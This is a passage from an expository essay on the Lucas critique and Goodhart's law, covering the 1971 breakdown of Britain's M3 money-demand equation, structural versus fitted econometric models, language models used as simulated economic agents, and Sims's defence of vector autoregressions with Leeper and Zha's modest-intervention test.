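Hacche's explanation was that the clearing banks had begun to compete for large deposits. They bid for this money in the money markets and issued certificates of deposit in their own names. A certificate of deposit is a receipt for a large fixed-term deposit, which the holder can sell. A company treasurer who had been lending spare cash to a local authority could now get a competitive rate from a clearing bank. When he moved the money, M3 rose, although none of the equation's explanatory variables had changed.

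The value of certificates held outside the banks rose from about £420 million in the third quarter of 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. Companies' holdings of M3 roughly doubled between 1971 and early 1974. Hacche also pointed to Canada, where banks expanded in much the same way after the country abolished a similar cartel in 1967.

Some of the growth in M3 came from companies borrowing from banks and depositing the money again. Banks tied their lending rates to base rates, which they changed slowly, while the rates they paid for large deposits moved with the market. At times the best customers could borrow for less than they could earn on a deposit. For example, at hypothetical rates of 10% on loans and 11% on deposits, a company that borrowed £1 million and deposited it would make £10,000 a year, and M3 would rise by £1 million without anyone having bought anything.

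Goodhart came to regard the narrow gap between lending and deposit rates as the main cause. One of the Bank's remedies narrowed it further. The Bank could order banks to place "special deposits" with it, which was supposed to limit their lending. Banks short of funds offered higher rates to attract deposits, which gave customers more reason to borrow and redeposit. He still thinks that much of the increase in M3 meant little for the real economy, though he accepts that easy money contributed to an unsustainable boom in 1972–73.

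The economists Michael Artis and Mervyn Lewis thought instead that the demand for money had not shifted and that people were temporarily holding more money than they wanted. Hacche asked why, if so, no excess had appeared in M1, or in personal holdings of M3 during 1972. He also asked why companies with unwanted deposits kept borrowing from their banks. His explanation accounted much better than theirs for companies that borrowed in order to make deposits.

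When he tested his own explanation, he found that the missing interest rate accounted for some of the break, but not all of it. He refitted the M3 equation to data up to the end of 1972. Without a deposit rate, the estimate of g was 1.01, which is absurd because it means that any disturbance to money holdings would grow for ever. When he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit from late 1971 onward, g fell to 0.82, and only one of the next five forecasts missed by more than two standard errors. But he had picked this version from four ways of splicing the new rate into the data, and he had only five quarters under the new system to fit it to. The long-run response of M3 to income also jumped from 0.45 to about 1.

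### The dispute over the Bank's statistics

Hacche had fitted his equations to quarterly changes, not levels, and had then corrected them for serial correlation, the tendency of one quarter's error to carry over into the next. Hendry and Mizon (1978), in *Serial Correlation as a Convenient Simplification, not a Nuisance*, challenged the Bank's study on this point. The issue is easiest to see with a single cause. Suppose that money m depends on income y, both in logarithms:

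mₜ = b·yₜ + uₜ, with uₜ = ρuₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where ρ is the share of last quarter's error u that persists and e is fresh noise. Substituting one equation into the other gives

mₜ = ρmₜ₋₁ + b·yₜ − ρb·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

An economist who makes the correction therefore assumes that the coefficient on last quarter's income is exactly −ρb. If ρ is 0.8 and b is 0.5, the coefficient must be −0.4. The data may be consistent with this restriction, in which case the economist has one fewer number to estimate, which is the convenience the title refers to. If the data show that the coefficient is zero, the correction distorts the other estimates. Fitting the equation to changes sets ρ at 1, an even stronger assumption, and leaves no term that draws money back toward the level that incomes would justify.

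Judging by Hacche's estimates, the critics seem to have had reason to worry. After taking changes, he needed values of ρ between −0.4 and −0.6. If the original errors were independent from quarter to quarter, taking changes would by itself create a correlation of −0.5 between neighbouring errors in the new equation, so he may have been correcting a problem he had introduced. However, he had also tried fitting the equations to levels, and those versions forecast worse, often much worse.

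The objection casts doubt on Hacche's measurement of money demand before 1971, and therefore on the size of the break. It does not show that a better method would have forecast M3, because no method could have estimated the effect of the gap between lending and deposit rates from years in which the gap never changed. Later work at the Bank also ran into trouble. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, Hotson (2010), a former Bank economist, quotes an internal note from 1977 that found "no obvious simple, single equation" for M3. A Bank study published in 1978 found reasonably stable relations for M1 through the 1970s. Hendry later developed more general tests of whether a fitted relation survives a change of policy.

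### The remark in Sydney

Goodhart's law comes from a conference on monetary economics that he attended in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, lists two papers by him. In a reprint of one of them, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the experience since the 1971 reform as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

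Goodhart introduced the law as an aside, naming it after himself in a sentence that began "Ignoring Goodhart's law", according to the blog post *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025). In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it, unlike the Lucas critique. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) gives a stricter version that omits the cautious "tend to", so that a regularity "will collapse" whenever a government seeks to rely on it for control.

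Most people now know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is about a single measure and the thing it stands for, whereas Goodhart was writing about a relation between quantities, such as M3, incomes and interest rates. A statistician in 1973 could have counted M3 perfectly and still have found that it no longer moved with incomes as before. If teachers drill pupils for an exam, by contrast, the marks become a poorer guide to what the pupils know.

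Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell put forward in the 1970s, is closer to Strathern's version. He held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

### Whether a target broke the relation

Goodhart's own recollection is close to the slogan. He recalls that central banks adopted money targets in the early 1970s, each choosing the measure of money that had been most steadily related to incomes. By 1975, he says, many of the relations between money and incomes had broken down, and those for the chosen measures had broken down the most.

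The dates do not fit this explanation well. Hotson puts the first published targets in West Germany in late 1974, followed by the United States, Switzerland and Canada in 1975. Britain published its first in July 1976, when the M3 equation had been failing for nearly five years. A measure that an official picks for having the best record out of several will also tend to do worse afterward, even if nobody uses it, because part of that record is probably luck.

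Needham's *Britain's money supply experiment, 1971-73* shows that the Bank was pursuing unpublished objectives for the money supply from 1971, so officials were already trying to steer money when the M3 relation broke. But the banks were responding to their new freedom to bid for deposits. They and their customers can hardly have been responding to objectives they had not been told about.

Hotson maintains that Britain's published targets were never based on an econometric equation. Officials forecast M3 by taking government borrowing, subtracting sales of government bonds to buyers other than banks, and adding bank lending and flows from abroad. The motives for publishing targets were largely political. Needham quotes Christopher McMahon, a senior Bank official, who hoped in July 1975 that a public target would put "a tighter rope around the Chancellor's neck" on spending. If Hotson is right,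 officials no longer had a useful relation between M3 and incomes for the 1976 targets to destroy.

His claim does not apply to 1971, however, when the Bank did use its equations, at least to calm the Treasury. In removing the old controls, officials relied partly on a relation that had held only while those controls were in place. Goodhart's sentence describes this decision better than it describes the published targets, if "pressure" includes relying on a regularity when redesigning policy.

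The British case closest to Strathern's slogan began in December 1973. The prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower money growth without higher interest rates, so Goodhart designed a scheme that penalised banks for taking on too many new interest-bearing deposits. A colleague named it the "corset", because it would hide the flab. Goodhart says he wrote the proposal "in a deeply cynical spirit". The scheme restricted deposits that were counted in M3, so it could reduce measured money growth without doing much to restrain spending. The M3 equation predicted too much growth in only one of Hacche's ten quarters, the first full quarter of the scheme. Hacche was not certain that the corset was the cause, since industry was on short-time working and some companies were unwinding their circular deposits.

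M1 may have held up in Britain because nobody had made it a target, but neither Canadian nor later British experience settles the question. The Bank of Canada did steer by a narrow measure of money, and its governor, Gerald Bouey, reputedly said later, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Goodhart's law would predict this, but Bouey's remark does not identify a cause. In Britain, M3 (in a version limited to sterling) was a published target by the early 1980s, and the Bank of England's equations for it broke down again. But the government was also deregulating the banks again, so targeting may not have been the cause.

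### Goodhart's tendency and Lucas's explanation

Goodhart and Lucas seem to have reached their conclusions separately. Lucas had a draft by 1973 and published in 1976, while Goodhart spoke in 1975. Radix UK's *Big data*, whose author interviewed Goodhart, says Goodhart did not know of Lucas's work at the time. The warning about the rules of the game dates from 1970, before Lucas's draft.

Goodhart's law does not specify why a relation breaks down, so it covers several causes. In his 1970 paper with Crockett, the relation depended on what the Bank itself did in the bond market. After 1971 the banks changed their behaviour because they had new freedoms. With the corset, officials had an interest in making the figures look better, which Goodhart later gave as one reason his law is broader than the Lucas critique. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds an example in which the measure had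 little effect on the outcome to begin with. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings.

Lucas explained in detail one cause of such failures, which is that a new policy rule changes what people expect. Some of the British evidence fits this. Hacche thought companies that feared a return of lending ceilings may have drawn on their overdrafts while they could and deposited the money. He could not say how much of the growth this explained.

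The main break can be explained without any change in expectations. A company treasurer may always have been willing to move cash for an extra percentage point of interest, but the clearing banks' cartel never gave him the chance. His response to the deposit rate would then be a structural parameter that the reform left unchanged. The equation failed because pre-1971 data could not identify that parameter.

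Lucas proposed a way to predict the effects of a new rule, whereas Goodhart's law comes with no such method. Steele considers the law more pessimistic than Lucas's critique and suspects that Goodhart overstated his case for effect. The law is also hard to test, because it doesn't specify how large the collapse will be or when it will happen, and if a relation survives, as M1's did, its survival can be attributed to a lack of pressure.

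Goodhart's advice in February 1971 gives more reason for hope than his law, because he correctly predicted which relation would fail. He worked out how customers would behave once banks could compete, and concluded that the M3 relation would break down and that M1 would be the safer guide. He could not say how far M3 would depart from its past relation, and he did not foresee that banks would push deposit rates above lending rates. To do better, he would have needed to know how strongly companies respond to the gap between the two rates, which could not be estimated from British data until after the reform.

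## The case for structural models: estimate what policy does not change

British company treasurers were probably as willing in 1970 as in 1973 to move cash for an extra point of interest. Structural economists try to estimate lasting features of behaviour like this one and use them to predict what people would do under a new policy. They accept Lucas's argument against the older models, and conclude from it that a model can still guide policy if it rests on features that the policy does not change.

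### Autonomy

The idea is older than Lucas's paper. In July 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum for a conference in Cambridge on the work that Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, had done for the League of Nations. Frisch objected that Tinbergen's equations described how economic series had moved together, but not necessarily how people would behave if conditions changed. He wanted "autonomous" relations, which hold even when other parts of the economy change. In the conference record *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one speaker described an autonomous relation as one that an economist can take out of one model and put into another. Frisch did not publish the memorandum, but Hendry and Morgan (2012) reprint it with Tinbergen's reply in *Autonomy of Economic Relations*.

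Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, took the term from Frisch and explained it with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. A driver who wants to go at a certain speed may need nothing more. But the relation does not explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction describe parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the other parts, so they still hold when the engine is worn.

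Haavelmo defined a relation's autonomy by imagining the set of all structures that might describe the economy in any situation likely to arise. The larger the part of this set in which a relation holds, the more autonomous it is. A relation derived by combining several others generally holds only where all of them do, so it is no more autonomous than they are. Haavelmo called such a relation "confluent". The throttle relation is confluent because it depends on the engine, the tyres and the road.

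Haavelmo noticed that economic data often look simpler than one would expect from theory. He thought it dangerous to leave a variable out of an equation because the fit is no worse without it. A variable can have a large potential influence and still explain nothing in a period when it hardly moved. The gap between British banks' lending and deposit rates was such a variable before 1971.

He also gave an example from banking, to which I have added figures. Suppose that banks lend more than savers deposit whenever their interest rate is below a certain "normal" rate. Each point below normal produces £10 million a year of excess lending, which raises prices by 1% a year. To protect their reserves, the banks raise their rate by half a point a year for every £10 million of excess lending. As long as they do this, prices rise by 2% for every point that the interest rate rises. An economist who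 mistook this relation for cause and effect would advise a government that wanted higher prices to raise interest rates. But in the model, holding the rate a point above normal makes prices fall by 1% a year.

The misleading relation fits the data perfectly, and the form of the equation does not show that it is misleading. Haavelmo showed that the same equation can be autonomous in one model and a by-product of two steady trends in another. He concluded that finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge and intuition, and called it "an art".

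Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, defines a parameter as structural if it stays the same under every modification in a specified family. An economist who calls a parameter structural therefore has to name the changes that are not supposed to affect it. According to Leamer, economists cannot learn from a data set what those changes will leave intact unless someone has in effect already tried them.

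### How much structure a question needs

A driver who stays on a flat, dry road only needs to know how the throttle affects speed. Jacob Marschak made a similar point about economics in 1953, which Heckman (2010) calls Marschak's Maxim in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. Heckman explains that many policy questions can be answered without knowing every structural parameter. It is often enough to know some combination of parameters that the policy leaves unchanged, and the combination is usually easier to identify than its parts.

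A well-run trial can show whether a city's bus subsidy has reduced car traffic without any theory of how people choose to travel. A second city that wants to use the result has to know what the effect depended on, such as how many residents own cars. If nobody has tried a policy, there is no result to use. Heckman argues that economists face untried policies all the time, and that only a model of why people respond can deal with them.

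In his example, a student enrols in college if the expected gain in lifetime earnings is greater than the cost. Tuition fees have varied, but the gain in earnings has not. Since only the difference between gain and cost matters in this model, cutting the cost by $1,000 should have the same effect as raising the expected gain by $1,000. An economist who has measured how enrolment responds to fees can then predict how it would respond to a rise in graduate pay, even though no such rise has happened before.

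The prediction depends on students treating the two sums alike. A student who cannot borrow may care much more about $1,000 due in September than about $1,000 spread over a career.

### Subsidies and harvesters

A small model shows what an economist has to know to predict the effect of a new policy rule. A government pays wheat farmers a subsidy that varies from year to year. Let xₜ be the amount by which this year's total exceeds its usual level, in millions of dollars, and suppose that

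xₜ = λxₜ₋₁ + noise.

Here λ is the share of any increase that lasts into the following year. If λ is 0.5, farmers who receive an extra $10 million this year can expect an extra $5 million next year and $2.5 million the year after.

A harvester lasts for many years, so a farmer thinking of buying one has to consider later subsidies too. Let yₜ be the number of harvesters that farmers order beyond the usual number:

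yₜ = a(xₜ + β·Eₜxₜ₊₁ + β²·Eₜxₜ₊₂ + …).

As in Lucas's consumption example, Eₜ marks an expectation formed in year t, and β does the work that d did there, discounting each further year. The number a is how many extra harvesters farmers order for each million dollars of discounted subsidy. With rational expectations, they know λ and expect λᵏxₜ in k years' time. The terms then form a geometric series, which adds up to

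yₜ = [a/(1 − βλ)]·xₜ.

An economist who fits a relation between orders and subsidies will estimate the fraction in brackets, c. If a is 1 and β is 0.9, c is 1.82 when λ is 0.5 and 5.26 when λ is 0.9. An extra $10 million in subsidies leads to about 18 more orders under the first rule and 53 under the second, although the farmers and the machines are the same. If the government switches from the first rule to the second, the relation fitted under the first predicts only about a third of the true response.

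To do better, the economist needs to know a and β separately, but cannot estimate them from a single regime's data. The subsidy record gives λ and the orders give c, so there are two measurements for three unknowns (a, β and λ). If λ is 0.5 and c is 1.82, any a and β that satisfy a = 1.82(1 − 0.5β) fit the data perfectly.

| Discount factor β | Value of a that fits the data | Predicted c if λ rises to 0.9 |
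|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.48 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 6.58 |

A longer record would measure 1.82 more precisely but would not narrow the range of values in the last column. In this model, an adviser who keeps using 1.82 after the rule changes is implicitly choosing the row in which farmers ignore the future. Structuralists often make this point to people who distrust their assumptions. Heckman complains that some economists believe they have made no assumptions when they have only left them unstated.

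Data from a second regime settle the matter. Write λ′ and c′ for its values. Eliminating a from the two expressions for the coefficients gives

β = (c′ − c)/(λ′c′ − λc),

which is 3.44/3.83, or 0.9. It follows that a is 1. The economist can now predict the response under rules that no one has tried. For λ = 0.7 the coefficient is 2.70, and for one-off subsidies, with λ = 0, it is 1. A straight line drawn through the two measured coefficients would give 3.54 and −2.49, and the negative figure would mean that a one-off subsidy puts farmers off buying harvesters.

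The two regimes have to be far enough apart to give a good estimate of β. Suppose the economist overestimates the second coefficient by 5%. If λ′ is 0.9, the estimate of β is 0.91, which is close. If λ′ is only 0.55, the estimate is 1.11, which would mean that farmers value next year's money more than this year's.

Farmers also have to know that the rule has changed. If λ has risen to 0.9 but they still think it is 0.6, they respond with a coefficient of 2.17. An economist who assumes they know the new rule will calculate that β is 0.34. Leamer criticized the research that followed Lucas on this point. Most of it treated expectations as settled, an assumption he thought not worth taking seriously in empirical work. He wanted economists to measure expectations directly, for instance with surveys, and reported that colleagues were amused by the suggestion. The error in this example is large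 enough to give him a good case.

The example also illustrates Marschak's point. If the government keeps λ at 0.5, it needs only the 1.82 to predict what next year's subsidy will do. Suppose instead that it promises the same sum this year and next, and nothing afterwards. The response for each million dollars a year is then a(1 + β), or 1.9. An economist who has seen such promises before can measure the 1.9 directly and use it to predict the effect of a larger promise of the same kind, without separating a from β.

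### Doing without a second regime

Governments often have data from only one regime, or none from a regime at all like the one they are considering. Structural economists then have to replace the missing data with an assumption.

The economist may take β from elsewhere. If farmers can borrow and save at 5%, a dollar next year is worth 1/1.05 of a dollar now, so β should be about 0.95. The economist then uses the data for λ = 0.5 to predict a coefficient of 6.67 at λ = 0.9. The true figure is 5.26, so an error of 0.05 in β causes a 27% error in the prediction. When λ is high, 1 − βλ is small, so slight mistakes in β change it by a large proportion.

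Another method uses the policy rule itself. Suppose the subsidy depends on its level in each of the last two years:

xₜ = λ₁xₜ₋₁ + λ₂xₜ₋₂ + noise.

Last year's subsidy now helps farmers to forecast next year's, so it affects their orders:

yₜ = m·xₜ + n·xₜ₋₁,

where m = a/(1 − βλ₁ − β²λ₂) and n = βλ₂m. If λ₁ is 0.5 and λ₂ is 0.2, with a and β as before, m is 2.58 and n is 0.46. An economist who has only the data can divide n by m to get 0.18, divide that by the λ₂ of 0.2 from the subsidy record, and find that β is 0.9. One regime has been enough.

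The equation n = βλ₂m is a cross-equation restriction because it ties a coefficient in the farmers' behaviour to a coefficient in the government's rule. Hansen and Sargent (1979), in *Formulating and Estimating Dynamic Linear Rational Expectations Models*, derived a convenient general formula for such restrictions. To use the formula, an economist tries values for a, β and the numbers in the policy rule, calculates every coefficient in both equations, and adjusts the values until the equations fit the data as closely as possible. To evaluate a new rule, the economist keeps a and β, puts in the new λs, and recalculates m and n.

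It is also possible to estimate a and β without working out the whole discounted sum. The harvester equation implies that

yₜ = a·xₜ + β·Eₜyₜ₊₁,

so this year's orders depend on this year's subsidy and on the orders expected next year. The economist can replace the expected orders with the actual ones. The difference between them is a forecasting error, and if farmers forecast rationally, nothing they knew this year should predict it. Variables known this year can therefore serve as "instruments", which separate the effects of a and β from the errors. Hansen and Sargent (1982), in *Instrumental Variables Procedures for Estimating Linear Rational Expectations Models*, compared their own procedures with estimators of this type. The approach still fails under the original one-lag rule, because then this year's subsidy is the only guide to next year's orders, and the data cannot separate its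 two roles.

Rational expectations can also make up for other kinds of missing data. In quarterly figures, a cycle that repeats once every four quarters looks exactly like one that repeats five times every four quarters, which engineers call aliasing. *Rational Expectations Models and the Aliasing Phenomenon* (Hansen and Sargent, 1980) showed that the cross-equation restrictions can single out one continuous-time process from those that would produce the same regularly sampled figures.

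The assumptions behind a restriction deserve as much suspicion as any others. Farmers who never think ahead, but who take a year to collect and spend part of their subsidy, could place orders that follow the same equation, with coefficients of 2.58 and 0.46. For them β is 0, and neither coefficient would change under a new rule. The economist arrived at 0.9 by assuming that last year's subsidy matters only as a guide to future ones, and the two coefficients don't support that assumption over the alternative.

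A richer policy rule offers some protection. With three lags, there are six coefficients to measure and only five unknowns, so the data can contradict the theory. *Rationality, specification tests, and macroeconomic models* applies such tests to models by Taylor and Sargent and recommends making them a routine part of building a model. A model might fail because its account of expectations is wrong or because something else in it is. Advance notice of policy can also help. Zadrozny (2022), in *Linear Identification of Linear Rational-Expectations Models by Exogenous Variables*, seeks identification from variables outside the model. In the one-lag example, if the government announces an extra $1 million for next year, farmers raise their orders now by 1.64, which is β times their response to the same sum paid today.

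Many economists lost patience with structural estimates in the 1980s. Estimates of how taxes affect hours of work varied with the assumptions, and Heckman concedes that some were absurd. In 1986 Robert LaLonde compared several standard methods with a randomised trial of a job-training programme, and many readers concluded that the methods could not reproduce the trial's result. Heckman replies that the comparison left out an obvious check, which was to test the models against data from before the programme. When he and Joseph Hotz did this, the models that passed came close to the trial's estimate. Heckman is defending his own work, though he cites later studies of other experiments with similar findings.

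The check is worth making, but it cannot solve the farmers' problem. Every row of the table above fits the old data perfectly, so they would all pass a test on those data.

### Models of whole economies

In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published a model that applied this approach to an entire economy. It contains a household that values consumption and leisure, firms that produce with labour and capital, and random changes in technology that set off booms and slumps. They wanted to use such models to predict how an economy would behave under a particular policy rule.

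Kydland and Prescott took many of their parameters from outside evidence, a practice known as calibration, instead of estimating them all from the series they hoped to explain. Calibration deals with the missing regime in the same way as taking β from an interest rate. Heckman warns that a parameter taken from another study may not suit the model it is used in.

Their model was the forerunner of the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models that central banks now use. These models are dynamic because today's choices depend on the expected future, stochastic because random shocks hit the economy, and general equilibrium because all prices and quantities are determined together. In the 1982 model, monetary policy had no effect on booms and slumps, so the model was of little use to a central bank. In the 1990s, Julio Rotemberg and Michael Woodford introduced a version in which firms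 cannot change their prices at will, so interest rates affect output.

Users of the Smets-Wouters model, the European Central Bank's version, start with a plausible range for each parameter, based on outside evidence, and revise it using seven eurozone series: output, consumption, investment, employment, real wages, inflation and the short-term interest rate. The bank's economists say the model can compete with purely statistical models at forecasting.

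The simplest models of this type have one equation for spending, one for prices and one for the central bank's rule. The price equation is

πₜ = κ·gₜ + β·Eₜπₜ₊₁,

where π is inflation and g is the gap between output and its normal level. It has the same form as the harvester equation, with κ in place of a. If a share λ of any output gap lasts into the next quarter, an economist who relates inflation to the gap will find a slope of κ/(1 − βλ). With κ at 0.1 and β at 0.99, the slope is 0.92 if λ is 0.9 and 0.20 if λ is 0.5. A central bank that learns to close output gaps faster will therefore see the fitted Phillips curve flatten, although firms set prices just as before.

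To evaluate a new interest-rate rule, economists who use structural models change the numbers in the rule and hold the model's other numbers fixed. They assume that the rule does not affect how patient households are, how willing they are to postpone spending or work longer hours, or how much firms can produce from given machines and labour. This assumption is reasonable for most changes in monetary policy. It is hard to see why households would become less patient when the central bank starts responding more strongly to inflation.

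It is harder to defend treating κ as fixed. In the usual version, a share θ of firms leave their prices alone in any quarter, and κ is proportional to

(1 − θ)(1 − βθ)/θ.

If θ is 0.75, a price lasts for a year on average, and if θ is 0.5, it lasts for six months. κ is about six times as large when θ is 0.5. A shopkeeper may well leave prices alone for a year when inflation is 2%, but is unlikely to when it is 20%. So κ may stay the same after a small change in the inflation target, but not after a return to the inflation of the 1970s.

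A structural economist can respond by modelling the decision to change prices, with the cost of repricing as the new fixed parameter. Haavelmo expected this kind of revision. He held that any system of relations might follow from a more basic one with greater autonomy, so he had no reason to think economists would ever find the most basic system.

Some questions need structure that the standard models leave out. Many of these models use one household to represent everybody, which may be adequate for a change in interest rates that affects most people alike. A government that plans to move money from savers to borrowers cannot learn much from such a model, because it does not distinguish between the two groups.

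### Language models as simulated people

Machine-learning models can forecast well without structural parameters. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, reviews their use in economics and reports that some central banks are experimenting with them to support or adjust DSGE models. He argues that accurate prediction is worthwhile in itself, but accepts that the Lucas critique still applies to machine-learning models.

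Large language models raise the same issue in a new form, since a researcher can ask one about a policy that no government has tried. The researcher might prompt the model to answer as a 50-year-old wheat farmer with 400 acres and a bank loan, describe a subsidy that will fade slowly, and record the number of harvesters in the reply. Repeating this with thousands of invented farmers would yield a prediction for the whole country. The method has some appeal even for a structural economist, because the training text comes from many countries and decades, and therefore from many policy regimes, and includes people's own explanations of their decisions.

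But a language model is fitted to text, so the link between a policy's description and the model's reply is also a fitted relation, which may or may not change with the policy as farmers' behaviour does. Suppose the simulated farmers match real ones when λ is 0.5, with a coefficient of 1.82. Farmers from any row of the table would do the same. The researcher could then describe a rule with λ at 0.9 and check whether the coefficient rises to 5.26, but that would compare the simulation with a theory of farmers rather than with real farmers. Past policy changes are a better test, provided that their results were not in the training text.

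To show that the simulation holds up under a new policy, a researcher would have to fix the model and the prompts, record predictions for a policy change that comes after the training text ends, and wait for the real response. One success would support using the same method for similar changes, which is as much as Leamer's definition allows for any parameter. A researcher who skips this test is assuming invariance. An economist who sets β at 0.9 makes the same assumption, but a critic can see that value and work out how much difference another would make, while the corresponding number in a language model is much harder to find.

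If thousands of farmers order harvesters at once, the price rises and some of the farmers change their minds. Simulated farmers who answer one at a time respond only to the price in the prompt, so the researcher still needs a model of the market to work out what the price will be.

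## The case for keeping fitted models when policy changes are small

A structural economist with data from only one regime has to assume something, such as the farmers' discount factor, to predict the effects of another. Christopher Sims, a colleague of Sargent's at the University of Minnesota, accepted Lucas's logic but thought economists rarely had good grounds for such assumptions and policymakers rarely needed them. A central bank deciding whether to raise its interest rate by a quarter of a point is usually applying a policy people already know, and past data contain many similar decisions.

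### Restrictions that nobody believes

To separate supply from demand, an economist needs something that affects one and not the other. Weather changes how much grain farmers harvest but hardly changes how much people want to eat, so a bad harvest shows how buyers respond to a higher price. Leaving the weather out of the demand equation is an identifying restriction. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, accepted restrictions of this kind but called the identification of the large models "incredible" because, he argued, they contained far more restrictions than economic theory could justify.

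One cause was that economists had built the models one equation at a time. A household decides jointly how much to spend and work and where to keep its savings, so in theory anything that affects one of these decisions can affect them all. If an interest rate belongs in the equation for bank deposits, it also belongs in the equations for consumption and hours of work. But model builders left variables out of some equations based on their own hunches about psychology. They also treated policy variables such as federal spending as if nothing in the economy influenced them.

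Expectations weaken even the good restrictions. Brazil's temperature doesn't affect how much Americans like coffee. But Americans who read about a Brazilian frost may stock up before the price rises, and then the weather affects demand as well as supply. Economists who assume rational expectations can recover the restriction by letting the frost affect demand only through the best forecast of the price. Sims replied that this works only if they know how many past periods matter in each equation, which they seldom do. The estimate of β from the two-lag subsidy rule depended on such knowledge. His objection therefore applies to Lucas's followers as well as to the Keynesians.

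Sims still thought the large models were useful for forecasting. A false restriction can improve a forecast because it leaves fewer numbers to estimate from limited data, and model builders usually notice and drop restrictions that fit badly. He proposed that economists stop pretending to know the restrictions and instead estimate what is now called a vector autoregression (VAR), in which every variable depends on the past values of all the variables. His own VAR had six variables.

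An economist who wants policy advice from a VAR still has to separate the central bank's reactions to the economy from its independent moves, or policy shocks. This requires an assumption, such as that output does not respond to interest rates within the month. If the assumption is wrong, the measured effect of policy is wrong too. In *Are forecasting models usable for policy analysis?*, Sims conceded that all such assumptions are doubtful, but claimed that an economist using a VAR can at least measure the doubt.

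### Decisions within a familiar regime

In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, Sims (1982) illustrated his second argument with a tax on peanuts. If the government has never taxed peanuts, an economist needs both the supply and demand curves to predict a tax's effect. If it has often changed the tax for unrelated reasons, such as a need for revenue, the economist can predict the effect of the next change from how prices and sales responded to past ones. Sims applied the same reasoning to expectations. A rise in interest rates changes what people expect of later rates, which affects their spending, but the measured response to past rises already includes that effect. Economists therefore don't need to model it separately as long as the next rise resembles the earlier ones.

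Sims thought that most policy decisions were small changes within an existing regime, since permanent changes of regime are rare by definition. Supporters of tight money and of easy money gain and lose influence, the public knows this, and over a long enough period the data will cover most mixtures of the two views. Even a central bank with a fixed aim, such as steady prices, can use fitted models, because it is easier to announce the aim and work out each month's action from projections than to publish a formula for every circumstance. Lucas and Sargent had declared the existing models of no value in guiding policy, but Sims called the critique "a cautionary footnote" to ordinary policy analysis.

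Lucas had already argued that slow changes in behaviour still matter, in reply to those who would rely on fitted models in the short run. Sims answered that even someone who recommends a new rule needs a short-run forecast. The rule may bring permanent gains and still be a mistake if its first few years are bad enough, and a theory of the long run does not describe those years.

In the footnote, Sims warned against extrapolation. If the money stock typically changes by about 3% a quarter, nobody should trust a model's prediction for a jump of 25%. He added that twelve successive increases of 3% call for the same caution if past changes showed no tendency to persist. Twelve such changes would typically add up to a rise or fall of about 10%, so a sequence that adds up to 36% has no precedent, even though each step is ordinary.

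In 1977 Kydland and Prescott described how economists could go wrong by treating the Phillips curve as a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The economists recommend some inflation. When people come to expect it and the gain in jobs disappears, the economists attribute this to an unrelated shift in the equation's constant and recommend more inflation. Sims thought the fault lay in the equation. He argued that economists who added past inflation to it would soon discover, without any theory of expectations, that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds its recent average. This is a reasonable defence of fitted models in general, but these economists would have made the discovery from inflation they had recommended.

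### Measuring whether an action is modest

Sims left open how unusual a policy has to be before people revise their view of the regime. Leeper and Zha (2002) proposed a test in *Modest Policy Interventions*. They split the effect of an intervention into a direct effect, which occurs if everyone believes the present regime is still in place, and an "expectations-formation effect", which arises when people begin to suspect that the regime has changed. A VAR can capture only the direct effect. They call an intervention modest if its direct effect is not much larger than the effects of ordinary policy shocks.

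Let εₖ be the policy shock in period k, measured in standard deviations, so that 1 is a shock of typical size. Let Cₛ be the effect of such a shock on output s periods later. After K periods, the test statistic is

η* = (C₀ε_K + C₁ε_{K−1} + … + C_{K−1}ε₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_{K−1}²).

The numerator is the total direct effect of the intervention, and the denominator is the typical total effect of K ordinary shocks. The intervention is modest if η* lies between −2 and 2.

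If each shock has the same lasting effect, the formula reduces to the sum of the shocks divided by √K. If a central bank tightens unexpectedly by one standard deviation every quarter, the statistic is 1 after one quarter, 1.7 after three and 2 after four, when the policy stops being modest. After twelve quarters it is 3.5, roughly the ratio of 36% to 10% in Sims's example. A single tightening of 1.5 standard deviations, followed by no further shocks, gives only 0.75 after a year.

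To see whether the test works, Leeper and Zha simulated an economy with two regimes, one where money grows by about 3% a year and one where it grows by about 13%. People know both regimes but cannot see which one is in force, so they estimate the probability of each from the money growth they observe. The table shows results for output after 48 months, in standard deviations of the direct effect. A positive shock is an unexpected increase in money. People begin 98% sure that they are in the low-growth regime, except in the fourth row, where they begin 98% sure that they are in the high-growth regime.

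| Policy shocks | η* for output | Further effect on output from changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔ every month | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| ⅓ every month | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 a month for four months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 0.2 every month, people expecting high growth | 1.04 | −2.01 |
| ⅔ every month, regimes of 6.4% and 9.4% | 3.32 | −0.06 |

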